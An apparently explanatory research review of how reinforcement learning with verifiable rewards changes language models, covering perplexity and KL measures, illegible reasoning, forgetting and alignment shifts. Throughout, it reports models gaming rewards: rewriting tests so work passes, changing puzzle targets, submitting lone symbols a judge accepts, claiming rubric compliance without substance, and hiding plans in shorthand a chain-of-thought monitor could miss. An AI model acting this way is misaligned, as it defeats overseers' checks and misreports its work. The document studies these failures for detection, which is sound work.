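Perplexity under the starting model can rise in all three cases, so it can't identify the cause. Scoring the same text with the trained model would pick out sampling accidents. Suppose the starting model gives an odd token a probability of 0.0001, which is a surprise of 9.2 nats. If the trained model gives it a probability of 0.2, the surprise is 1.6 nats, and training has made the token 2,000 times more likely. If the trained model gives it 0.0002, the surprise is 8.5 nats, and the token is probably a sampling accident.

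Neither model can distinguish shorthand from residue, so telling them apart requires editing the text. One way is to have another model paraphrase the reasoning in plain English. If accuracy then falls, the original passage may have contained information that the paraphrasing model couldn't interpret, or the paraphrase may have introduced a mistake. Paraphrasing ordinary passages in the same way would give a baseline for such mistakes.

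The explanations can also apply in sequence. An odd word that first appears by accident becomes residue if training reinforces it, and if it regularly appears in the same kind of situation, it could later come to carry information. A test early in training might show that a model doesn't use its odd words, and the same test much later might show that it depends on them. The reported fall in accuracy in released models is therefore compatible with the apparently useless nonsense in the small ones.

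Language mixing can also fit more than one row. A Chinese term might be the shortest exact name for a concept, a habit reinforced because it happened to appear in a few correct solutions, or a stray token sampled at high temperature. Replacing the term with its English equivalent is easier than paraphrasing nonsense, because a translator can check that the meaning is unchanged.

### Unusual but correct mathematics

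The starting model may assign a correct but unusual step, such as a new substitution, as low a probability as a nonsense word. Once the trained model has defined its new notation, later uses are easy to predict. A private shorthand used consistently would follow the same pattern, so even per-token probabilities may not distinguish it from valid notation.

But a model can learn to solve a hard problem without a large rise in perplexity. If the starting model solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts, the trained model could succeed every time by writing only those correct solutions, in the same proportions as before. The KL divergence would be log 100, or 4.6 nats per response, which is less than 0.001 nats per token for a 5,000-token solution. A large rise in perplexity must therefore come from something beyond selecting solutions the starting model already wrote, such as a more varied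 style, a new method or nonsense.

Distinguishing a new method from nonsense requires checking the mathematics. A formal proof checker can do this for some problems, and an expert can do it for others. Asking a language model is cheaper but less certain. *CLORE* (2026) asks three commercial models what percentage of a solution is illegible or irrelevant and averages their estimates. It tells them that a solution with a correct final answer can still contain illegible reasoning.

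Averaging the three judges' scores reduces the effect of one judge's quirks, but all three may fail to understand the same advanced step and mark it as uninterpretable. The score also counts both corrupted text and digressions. A solution that is off topic for a tenth of its length could receive the same 10 percent as one with a tenth of its words scrambled, although only the second is hard to read.

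### Reading reasoning for signs of misbehaviour

Legibility matters most when people monitor the chain of thought for misbehaviour. A coding model might write that it can't fix a program and will change the tests instead. A person or another model reading this could stop the coding model. If it writes the plan in private shorthand, the reader may miss it, even if the rest of the reasoning is clear. Sullivan and Koller connect this concern with recent incidents of AI agents acting in unintended ways, including OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face.

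Mixed languages are a smaller obstacle, since a reviewer can translate them. Asking the model to reason in the reviewer's language is less reliable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, whose company released the Greek models in August 2026, told four of them to reason in English about Greek questions. One complied 62.5 percent of the time, another 44.8 percent, and the other two never did, although all four had the same SFT recipe. An extra reward for obeying the instruction raised the second model's rate to 53.9 percent. The developers recommend testing each model before relying on such instructions.

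Rewarding readable text doesn't guarantee that the text reflects how the model reached its answer. While testing a draft of their reward, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that a response in fluent Greek with no calculation could receive full marks. They fixed this before training by requiring an intermediate value in the reasoning. A similar gap could let a model write prose that reassures a reviewer but doesn't show how it reached its answer.

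Another language model may be able to read reasoning that a person can't. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2026), who prompted models to compress text until people could no longer read it, though it remained almost as useful to the models. A model could therefore translate illegible reasoning for a human reviewer, who would then need a way to check the translation.

Users of commercial models already see milder changes, and some have built tools to translate the idiosyncratic prose of Anthropic's Claude models into plain English. In one example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" becomes "Only owners can merge". The original is irritating but understandable, and the example alone can't show whether RLVR caused the style. A few striking fragments of more serious illegibility can't show how often it occurs or whether it hides anything important. Developers could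 show how common it is by publishing the share of reasoning that independent readers can't follow, along with the sampling temperature and how much the readers agreed with one another.

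## Bug fixes, stories and altered tests

Training can greatly change a model's output while leaving every sentence and line of code readable. Damani and colleagues looked for such changes in repaired programs, short stories and a number puzzle whose test the model could edit. They measured style by counting edits and labelling features of the stories, and did not report perplexity. They also tried rewarding style alongside correctness.

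### Rewarding human-like form

Their method trains two models together. The generator writes responses, and a second model, the discriminator, learns to tell those responses from a set of demonstrations, most of them written by people. The generator's reward is

$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}(y \equiv y^*)\; D(\phi(y), x),$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is a demonstration, and $\phi(y)$ is the part or summary of the response that it sees. A wrong response earns nothing, whatever its style.

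If outputs of one kind make up a share $p$ of the demonstrations and a share $q$ of the generator's correct outputs, an ideal discriminator gives each of them the score

$$\frac{p}{p+q}.$$

Suppose people fix a bug with a small patch 90 percent of the time and a full rewrite 10 percent of the time, while the generator's correct fixes are 30 percent patches and 70 percent rewrites. A correct patch then scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75 and a correct rewrite scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.125, so training favours patches. The difference disappears once the generator patches and rewrites as often as people do, whereas a fixed bonus for short edits would still favour patches.

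Damani and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them. Adding them made little difference in bug fixing but worked much worse on the puzzle, where a response that passed an altered test still earned a full point for passing.

### Programs rewritten from scratch

For bug fixing, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming contests and tested it on another 500. Each program came with tests and a human fix. RL started from the instruction-tuned model instead of an SFT version, because the human fixes included no reasoning for SFT to imitate.

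The researchers measured style by edit distance, the number of tokens inserted or deleted to turn the faulty program into the fix. People usually change little when they fix a bug. The researchers prompted the model to correct the code and not rewrite everything, but with RLVR it learned to rewrite programs from scratch. The discriminator method raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent, about as high as with RLVR, and its edits were close in size to human ones. SFT also produced small edits but hardly improved accuracy.

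In one printed example, the faulty program sorts a list incorrectly and uses the wrong symbol for a power. The SFT model corrects the symbol but leaves the sorting error. The model trained with the discriminator corrects both and leaves most of the other lines alone. The RLVR model shows its tendency to rewrite by replacing the program with a new function, but that function is also wrong.

A programmer has to review every changed line, so a large edit takes more work even if it passes the tests. But edit distance doesn't show whether the new program is better or worse. Renaming a variable that appears 20 times counts as 40 edits but doesn't change how the program runs.

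Perplexity under the starting model could rise or fall when a model stops patching code and starts rewriting it. Suppose a 200-token patch copies 190 tokens from the prompt at 0.02 nats each and changes 10 tokens at 2 nats each, which gives a perplexity of 1.13. A new program of the same length has a perplexity of 1.22 if its tokens average 0.2 nats, but 1.11 if it uses very standard code that averages 0.1. The edit distance from the original code would be large for both new programs.

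### Ominous stories

For story writing, Damani and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT on 25,000 popular stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. They call the next stage RLVR, but its reward was a model's judgement rather than a verifiable check. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite compared each generated story with a human one and chose the better. The changes in style may therefore partly reflect over-optimisation of a learned reward, as in the earlier experiments that plotted reward against KL.

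GPT-5.5, using a different prompt, judged the finished models on 200 stories. The discriminator method raised the share of stories that beat the human version from 2 to 22 percent, and RLVR did slightly better. GPT-5.5 also labelled each story with 15 features, such as tone, pacing and amount of dialogue. More than half the RLVR stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of the human ones. GPT-5.5 labelled about 30 percent of the RLVR stories as overwritten, and almost none of the stories from the other methods.

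The researchers summarised such differences with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. If 50 percent of the stories in one group and 10 percent in the other are ominous, the distance for tone is at least 0.40. Averaged over all 15 features, the RLVR stories were the furthest from the human ones. They also had the least varied features.

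Training with the discriminator produced stories closer to the human ones, though the comparison favours that method. The discriminator read summaries of each story's plot, characters, style and tone, so training targeted some of the features that GPT-5.5 later labelled. When the discriminator read whole stories instead, it relied heavily on their length, and the generator's response length swung up and down during training.

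SFT also moved the stories' features away from those of human stories and lowered their win rate. Many of the stories lost coherence and became repetitive. A story with low perplexity under this SFT model would therefore not necessarily have resembled human writing.

### A test the model could edit

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built the number puzzle for *Countdown-Code*. The model receives two files. One contains a few numbers, a target and a blank for an arithmetic expression that reaches the target. The other contains the test. The model returns both files, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by changing the test to accept anything.

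Damani and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on this task, starting with SFT on solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, 10 percent of which cheated. They measured hacking as the gap between the share of responses that passed the returned test and the share that passed the original one. The model trained with RLVR soon abandoned the arithmetic and altered the test. The discriminator method raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 percent, with a hacking rate of about 1 percent. In one case, with the numbers 2, 29 and 54 and a target of 56, the model trained with the discriminator tried 11 expressions that failed before finding (54/2) + 29, while the RLVR model immediately altered the test.

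Under the discriminator method, hacking rose around step 30 and then fell almost to zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacks became common, the discriminator classified them as the generator's output. The formula for an ideal discriminator shows how this could happen when 10 percent of demonstrations are hacks.

| Hacks among the model's passing responses | Score for a hack | Score for an honest solution |
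|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

An ideal discriminator would penalise hacks only while they were more common than in the demonstrations, and would reward them once they became rarer. That behaviour doesn't explain why the hack rate fell to 1 percent. The real discriminator may have learned to penalise altered tests more broadly, or it may have distinguished the generator's hacks from o4-mini's. Damani and colleagues don't claim that the method will always prevent hacking.

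Their measure may also miss one kind of hack. They describe running the original test on the solution file that the model returned, so a model could change the target in that file to match an expression it had already found. Khalifa and colleagues found that the same 3-billion-parameter model used this trick in all its hacks when they applied RLVR without SFT first. After SFT on o4-mini's solutions, a 7-billion-parameter model almost always altered the test instead. The measure is therefore probably less likely to miss hacks by models that were first trained on those solutions.

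### KL penalties and hacking

A KL penalty, which keeps the trained model near the SFT model, prevented these changes less effectively than the discriminator method. Damani and colleagues tested RLVR with coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. On the number puzzle, the hacking rate stayed above 96 percent with all three, compared with 1 percent for the discriminator method. In story writing, a stronger penalty kept more of the human-like features but lowered the win rate, and even with the strongest penalty, the stories were less human-like than those from the discriminator method.

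Their explanation is that a KL penalty works on tokens, while hacking is a property of the whole response. A hacked response may reuse many of the SFT model's ordinary tokens and local patterns, so its KL could stay low. They didn't report the KL of the hacked responses, so this remains a hypothesis. The distinction between tokens and whole responses is also less sharp than it sounds, because the KLs at each position add up to the KL for whole responses, as in the earlier derivation.

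The SFT model's existing tendency to hack makes the problem worse. Khalifa and colleagues found that SFT data containing about 1.2 percent hacks was enough to make several models prone to hacking during RLVR. Their hacking rates were near zero after SFT, but RLVR raised two of them above 96 percent. Without SFT, only two of the eight models tested learned to hack.

Suppose the SFT model hacks in 2 percent of its responses, solves the puzzle honestly in 20 percent and fails in 78 percent. A model that always hacked, in the same way as the SFT model, would have a KL from it of log 50, or 3.9 nats per response. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty would be 0.039, while the reward for passing the test is 1. Cancelling that reward would take a coefficient of about 0.26, which is 26 times the largest one tested.

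Even if training optimised the penalised objective perfectly, some hacks would remain. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that under the exact solution given earlier, responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. In this example, hacks would make up about 9 percent of responses and honest solutions 91 percent. That is far better than the 96 percent hacking rate in the experiment, but the difference in the objective is small. With a coefficient of 0.01, the ideal mixture scores 0.985 and a model that always hacks scores 0.961. With so small a difference, training can easily settle on hacking when hacks work on every problem and honest solutions require a search.

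*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. A KL penalty limits how far a model moves but not in which direction, so it guarantees that hacking stays rare only if the reference model rarely hacks and the KL is small. By the inequality the paper uses, the probability of hacking can differ from the reference model's by at most the square root of half the KL. This limit is 10 percentage points at a KL of 0.02 nats, but it exceeds 100 points at 3.9 nats and so no longer constrains the hacking rate.

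These calculations don't rule out the explanation from Damani and colleagues, but they show that the penalty, as in Yue and colleagues' maths experiment, may have been too weak to stop even hacked responses that looked quite unusual. Testing coefficients well above 0.01 and reporting the KL of hacked and honest responses separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Perplexity of an altered test

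If hacked responses stay close to the SFT model, perplexity under that model could stay steady while the trained model stops doing the task. Response length could also hide the change. An honest response has to copy out the whole test file, which is easy to predict because the file is in the prompt.

Suppose an honest response has 300 tokens of reasoning at 0.4 nats each and 300 copied tokens at 0.005 nats each. Its perplexity is 1.22. A hacked response might have 40 tokens of reasoning at 0.4 nats each, one decision to alter the test at 3 nats, and 59 routine tokens at 0.05 nats each. Its perplexity is 1.25. The two perplexities are nearly the same, even though the hacked response is a sixth as long and contains almost no arithmetic.

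Changing the target would be even harder to detect from perplexity. If the model writes "81" where the original file has "56", and the new number adds 7 nats to a 600-token response, perplexity rises by 1.2 percent. A simple comparison of the returned file with the original would show the change.

Other measures of distance may separate hacks more clearly. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compared responses using a reward model's internal representations instead of token probabilities. In those representations, hacked responses stood out from the SFT model's responses, and the paper used this difference to build a statistical test for hacking. The paper studied training on human preferences, so the result may not carry over to altered tests.

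### Single symbols and gibberish

Some reward hacking is much easier to notice. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems without a KL penalty. Rule-based checkers accepted almost no wrong answers but rejected about 14 percent of correct ones, often because the format differed. A checker might reject 45°, for example, when the listed answer was π/4. To recover correct answers, the researchers had a small language model recheck every rejected response.

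An off-the-shelf model in this role raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 percent. The researchers then fine-tuned the same model to judge answers, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of examples but worse as a source of reward. After about 450 training steps, the rewards it gave surged, but rewards based on GPT-4o's judgements of the same responses did not. The maths model's accuracy eventually collapsed. It had learned to submit a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long run of meaningless text, and the fine-tuned judge accepted both.

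A person would notice either failure at once, but the single-symbol responses might barely change perplexity. Suppose half of a model's responses are ordinary 1,000-token solutions that average 0.3 nats per token, and the other half are a single brace with a surprise of 8 nats. Perplexity over all the tokens would be 1.36, compared with 1.35 for the ordinary solutions alone, but average response length would fall by about half. Long gibberish would raise perplexity sharply unless it became repetitive.

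Accuracy on ordinary responses poorly predicted which judge would fail during training, and so did some direct attacks. When Huang and colleagues fed gibberish to the judges, the off-the-shelf judge accepted it 20.8 percent of the time and the fine-tuned one 10.6 percent. But the maths model exploited only the fine-tuned judge during training. Huang and colleagues suggest that the maths model wasn't strong enough to find the off-the-shelf judge's weaknesses. A third judge, trained to give a verdict without written reasoning, never accepted the gibberish, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training.

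### Claims of compliance

A model can also earn rewards with fluent sentences that describe a good answer without giving one. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found this in *OPD Before RL* when they trained models to answer open-ended science questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should include. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checked which criteria a response met, so this reward also depended on a model's judgement.

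The baseline model was trained first by SFT on responses from a larger model, which could see the rubric and was told to maximise its score, and then by RL on the rubric reward. One task asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The trained model wrote that its response presented the full derivation and was at least 7,000 words long, and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." This response received full marks, while another model's response, which gave actual formulas, received 0.648.

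To measure this habit, Wang and colleagues searched for phrases that mentioned the rubric or praised the response itself. They then told Qwen3-32B to regrade the flagged responses, quoting evidence and giving no credit for claims alone. The table compares the baseline with a model trained before RL by on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own responses and learns to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token.

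| Training before RL | Responses flagged at step 600 | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The phrase search found a clear change in style, and regrading showed that much of the baseline's score depended on it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's SFT examples included some claims of compliance, which RL then reinforced. The RL stage used a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, which again failed to stop the habit. The size of the damage is less certain. On a separate set of questions, GPT-4o-mini was also used as a grader and told to ignore such claims, and it gave the two training methods closer scores, 0.682 and 0.735 for the 3-billion-parameter models and 0.815 and 0.829 for the 7-billion-parameter models.

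Phrase matching finds only the habits that researchers think to look for. In another run, the larger model was told to write a complete answer but not to maximise its score. During training, it began to write outlines, using bullet points to tell the reader to "discuss" or "provide" something. By step 896, a new search rule flagged 42.6 percent of its responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. A search for claims of compliance could have missed these outlines. Regrading was necessary because the new rule can also flag legitimate advice.

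### Likelihood and answer quality together

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing perplexity itself in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. Their tasks combined a request with constraints that a program could check, such as including exactly five numbers. A program can count the numbers without checking whether the response answers the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, met that constraint by replying "No. 0 1 2 3 4," to a request that it answered well without the constraint.

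The researchers trained four Qwen3 configurations and one Tülu 3 model, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well each response answered the request, on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives averages across the five models.

| Training | Constraints satisfied | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| RLVR | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| RLVR with a likelihood range | 34.6% | 4.59 |

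They also measured the average log-probability per token that the frozen starting model gave each response when shown the request without the constraints. This is the negative logarithm of perplexity. It fell under RLVR as quality fell, so perplexity rose. But part of that rise may reflect obedience to the constraints, since a response with exactly five numbers is improbable when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

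Directly rewarding high probability caused the opposite problem. The model produced highly predictable text, such as repeated phrases, which raised the log-probability, and so lowered perplexity, without improving the answers. In the other experiment, perplexity rose as the answers got worse.

The likelihood range in the table was meant to prevent both failures. Before training, the starting model answered each request once with the constraints and once without them, and the log-probabilities of those two responses set the range. Suppose they are −1.5 and −0.9. A response that satisfies every constraint earns 1.1 if its log-probability is within the range, such as −1.2, 1 if it is below the range, such as −2.0, and nothing if it is above the range, such as −0.5. With this reward, average log-probability stayed near its starting level and quality didn't deteriorate, although the model satisfied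 fewer constraints than under plain RLVR. The steady log-probability isn't independent evidence of quality, because the reward encouraged it.

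## Forgetting and alignment after training for correctness

Training a model on maths problems can change how well it answers factual questions, follows instructions or refuses dangerous requests. Nobody can test every ability the model had before training, so it would be useful if the distance it moved on the trained task, which is fairly easy to measure, predicted the damage to its other abilities.

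### Distance and forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for such a predictor. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, they trained many versions, some with SFT and others with RL that rewarded success and had no KL penalty. They then tested unrelated abilities, such as commonsense reasoning and coding for the language model and opening drawers for the robot.

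RL left these abilities almost unchanged. SFT could reach similar scores on the new tasks, but only with substantial forgetting, which was worst after maths training. The SFT examples came from other models (DeepSeek-R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry), so SFT also taught the model to imitate unfamiliar writing.

To study forgetting with less compute, the researchers built a small image classifier that recognised clothing and classified handwritten digits as even or odd. For an even digit, any even label from 0 to 8 counted as correct. They then trained the classifier further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. RL rewarded any correct label, while one SFT version learned to answer "0" for every even digit and "1" for every odd one.

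Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence on the new task, with the starting model first:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

A curve fitted to KL divergence with the starting model first accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. KL in the opposite order accounted for 93 percent, and measures of how much the model's parameters had changed accounted for 34 to 58 percent. In the language-model experiments, KL with the starting model first accounted for 71 percent.

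Perplexity under the starting model combines KL in the opposite order with entropy, and this combination may not show the difference between the two kinds of training. Suppose that, for an even digit, the starting classifier gives each even label a probability of 18 percent and each odd label 2 percent. The table compares two ways of reaching 99 percent accuracy.

| After training | KL, starting model first (nats) | Perplexity under the starting model |
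|---|---|---|
| Each even label 19.8%, each odd label 0.2% | 0.14 | 5.68 |
| "0" 98.2%, every other label 0.2% | 3.16 | 5.68 |

Perplexity falls from 6.92 to 5.68 in both cases because the starting model gave all the even labels the same probability. The reverse measurement, with the trained model as the scorer, would distinguish the two cases.

Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the distance deliberately. For the digit task, they calculated which always-correct distribution of labels was closest to the starting model and used it for SFT. The resulting classifier forgot even less than the RL version. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. These results suggest that the distribution a model learns matters more than whether it learns by SFT or RL. It is still unknown why a larger shift on one task would harm performance on another,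 and the researchers did not test models as large as leading commercial systems.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to stay close

In RL, unlike SFT, the model learns from its own samples and from wrong answers. To see which difference matters, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. One was ordinary GRPO, and another trained only on the model's own correct answers. The other two used text from outside models, one with wrong answers and one without. The models trained on their own samples stayed closer to the starting model and forgot less, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

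RL can reinforce only responses that the model samples, whereas SFT can demand one that it would almost never have written. The researchers support this explanation with a theorem that RL with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^*\cap\,\Pi} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $P^*$ contains the models that always succeed and $\Pi$ contains those that the network can represent. This KL is in the opposite order to the one that best predicted forgetting.

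The theorem also assumes a mathematical structure that neural networks don't generally have, as the researchers acknowledge. It further assumes that every update fits the reweighted samples almost perfectly, whereas RL normally takes a small step and samples again. In the earlier example, small steps nearly doubled the ratio between algebra and geometry, while the closest always-correct model would have kept it the same. RL can therefore stay closer than SFT to the starting model and still lose some of that model's solutions, as it did in the maths experiments.

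### Fifteen measures of alignment

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of behaviour in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained four instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems and, separately, on programming problems. They measured 15 aspects of alignment before and after training, including refusal of harmful requests, hallucination, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the evidence), social bias, stated interest in power and instruction following.

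For each model and measure, they averaged the change over the two training tasks, which gave 60 results per training method. They called a result equivalent to the starting model's only if a statistical test showed that the change was smaller than 5 percentage points in either direction.

| Training | Mean absolute change | Equivalent | Undecided | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 1.53 points | 47 | 10 | 3 |
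| SFT | 4.96 points | 32 | 10 | 18 |

The undecided results aren't evidence of safety, and some could reflect small test sets. One of the hallucination tests has 250 questions. If two models each hallucinated on about half of them, a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference would extend about 7 points either way, so the test couldn't confirm equivalence within 5 points even if the true rates were identical. The averages can also hide changes, since a rise after maths training would cancel out an equal fall after programming training.

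A shift can be an improvement. All three shifts under RLVR occurred in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which became more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but hallucinated much more. The changes under SFT were split about evenly between improvements and declines, and ranged from a loss of 26.0 points to a gain of 18.4.

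Elcock and colleagues did not measure perplexity or KL, but they tested adding a KL penalty to SFT for two of the models. At the largest coefficient, 0.5, the penalty reduced the mean absolute change from 4.68 points to 2.29. (These averages cover more detailed measures than the table does.) The penalty limited beneficial changes as well as harmful ones, as expected of a method that only pulls the model back towards its starting point.

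The difference between RLVR and SFT may be partly due to the training settings. The RLVR runs had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005, took about half as many steps and used learning rates two to four times lower. Each combination of model, task and method also had only one run, so the study can't show how much the results vary with the random seed.

### Harmful requests after maths training

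*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, a study by Cho, Song and colleagues published by Amazon, tested Qwen2.5 models on about 1,400 unsafe prompts from five benchmarks and used a classifier to identify harmful responses. On average, six models trained with RLVR gave harmful responses 3.2 percentage points less often than their starting models. Two SFT models gave them 24.8 points more often.

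The RLVR average combines increases and decreases in the rate of harmful responses. On the largest benchmark, a maths-specialised model's rate fell from 62.6 percent to 52.6 percent after one RLVR run and to 38.0 percent after another. A 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 9.9 to 15.7 percent, an increase of nearly four standard errors. On the four smaller benchmarks, that model's rate changed by at most 2.5 percentage points.

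The comparison with SFT doesn't control for how much each model learned. The next table shows three models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

| Model | Harmful responses, largest benchmark | Accuracy, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.9% | 13.3% |
| RLVR | 15.7% | 16.7% |
| SFT (OpenThinker) | 27.5% | 60.0% |
| SFT (s1.1) | 50.3% | 53.3% |

The exam has 30 problems, so the RLVR model's improvement amounts to one extra problem, while the SFT models solved 12 to 14 more. The RLVR model may have stayed safer partly because training changed it less. *RL's Razor* is better evidence on this point because it compares forgetting at similar levels of success on the new task.

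Cho and colleagues also derive a limit on how much safety can change. They group a model's possible responses to a prompt into paths, and assume that each path $r$ has a fixed probability of success $g(r)$ and a fixed probability of being safe $s(r)$. They also assume that training reaches the exact optimum of the reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. With $w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}$, the change in safety is then

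$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}.$$

If success and safety are independent, their covariance is zero and training doesn't change safety. If unsafe paths succeed more often than safe ones, training makes the model less safe.

Without independence, Cho and colleagues can guarantee only that the change in safety is no larger than the square root of the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance between the trained and reference models. That limit can be too loose to help. Suppose half of the reference model's responses follow paths that always succeed and the other half follow paths that always fail. With the very small $\beta$ values used in the experiments, the optimal model would follow only the successful paths. The chi-squared divergence would be 1, so the limit would allow safety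 to change by 100 percentage points.

The formula also treats each prompt separately. A maths reward doesn't favour any particular answer to a request for a weapon, so the formula predicts no change in the response. In a real network, maths training can change that response through shared parameters. This effect is the main reason to worry about damage outside the trained task, but the theory leaves it out, so only the experiments provide evidence about it.

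### Answering instead of abstaining

The position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* is less reassuring. It focuses on the side effects listed earlier: fewer abstentions, poorer calibration and weaker instruction following. A reward that scores a wrong answer the same as an honest "I don't know" encourages guessing, because a guess is sometimes right.

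Guessing can raise accuracy and still make a model less reliable. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions, gets 30 right and declines the other 40. After training, it answers all 100 and gets 4 of the 40 it had declined right. Its score rises from 30 to 34, but its wrong answers rise from 30 to 66.

The paper compares related models on factual questions. The SFT models in the table learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. The accuracy figures cover only questions that all the compared models attempted.

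| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B, SFT | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, RL | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B, SFT | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, RL | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The drop in abstentions is large and consistent, but SFT alone produced it in both Qwen families. Calibration worsened in the 14-billion-parameter models, barely changed between the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned and RL models, and improved substantially from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1. The paper acknowledges that these problems are neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR, since similar patterns appear after SFT on long reasoning and after training on human preferences.

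The evidence on instruction following is also mixed. The paper cites studies in which reasoning training weakened it, especially in long responses, and one in which RLVR improved it. Elcock and colleagues found three shifts after RLVR, none of them in instruction following. The rise in hallucination in their Llama model fits the concern about abstention, because the model had started answering more of the questions in that test.

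Perplexity measured on maths solutions could easily miss this problem. If the maths prompts never call for "I don't know", the model's solutions could look unchanged while it guesses more on factual questions.

### Moving further and keeping more

*SoFT* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares distance with retained ability, which tests whether a larger distance necessarily means more damage. Its methods are all supervised, so the results don't show how RLVR models behave. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 36,000 examples of maths, code, science and general reasoning written by several larger models.

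They measured distance by KL divergence, taken in the same order as in *RL's Razor*, over the first 128 tokens of example responses held out from training. They measured retention by counting how many of the benchmark problems solved by the starting model the trained model could still solve. At 1.5 billion parameters, methods that moved the model further generally left it able to solve fewer of these problems.

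Two methods did not follow the pattern at 7 billion parameters. DFT gives more weight to example tokens that the model already considers likely, while Rho-1 trains only on selected tokens. DFT moved the model far from its starting point but kept many of its earlier successes, while Rho-1 moved it less but kept fewer. On a set of short programming tasks, the starting model solved 68.8 percent, the DFT model 71.7 percent and the Rho-1 model 30.2 percent.

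Distance was still informative about retention for the researchers' own method, SoFT, which raises the probability of each example token only to a chosen minimum and keeps the relative probabilities of the alternatives. SoFT moved the models about a tenth as far as ordinary SFT, and its retention was among the highest at both model sizes.

Part of the mismatch may come from measuring distance and retention on different text. The opening tokens of an example can't show whether a model later fails to finish its program or gives its answer in the wrong format. But anyone using distance to predict damage would face the same problem, because the damage would also be in text they hadn't measured. Similar vocabulary didn't guarantee retention either. L2-SP, another method, penalises changes to the model's parameters. It kept the 7-billion-parameter model's token frequencies close to those of the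 starting model but still retained fewer of the starting model's successes.

### From a correlation to a warning

A correlation across many runs can help researchers choose a training method, but it may not be enough to identify whether a particular run has gone wrong. The relationship Shenfeld and colleagues found between KL divergence and forgetting in language models left 29 percent of the variation in forgetting unexplained. If forgetting varied across runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, predictions based on KL would typically miss by about 2.7 points, which could be more than the damage a developer wants to detect.

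The correlation may also be weaker among RLVR runs alone. Much of the contrast in *RL's Razor* was between SFT runs, which often caused a lot of forgetting, and RL runs, which caused very little. A measure that separates those two groups well can still be poor at identifying which RL run caused the most forgetting.

The rarer serious damage is, the larger the share of flagged runs that are false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 RLVR runs cause serious damage, and a KL threshold flags 40 of them along with 10 percent of the 950 harmless runs. Only 40 of the 135 flagged runs, about 30 percent, would be harmful. The threshold might help decide which models to test further, but exceeding it would be a poor reason to discard a run.

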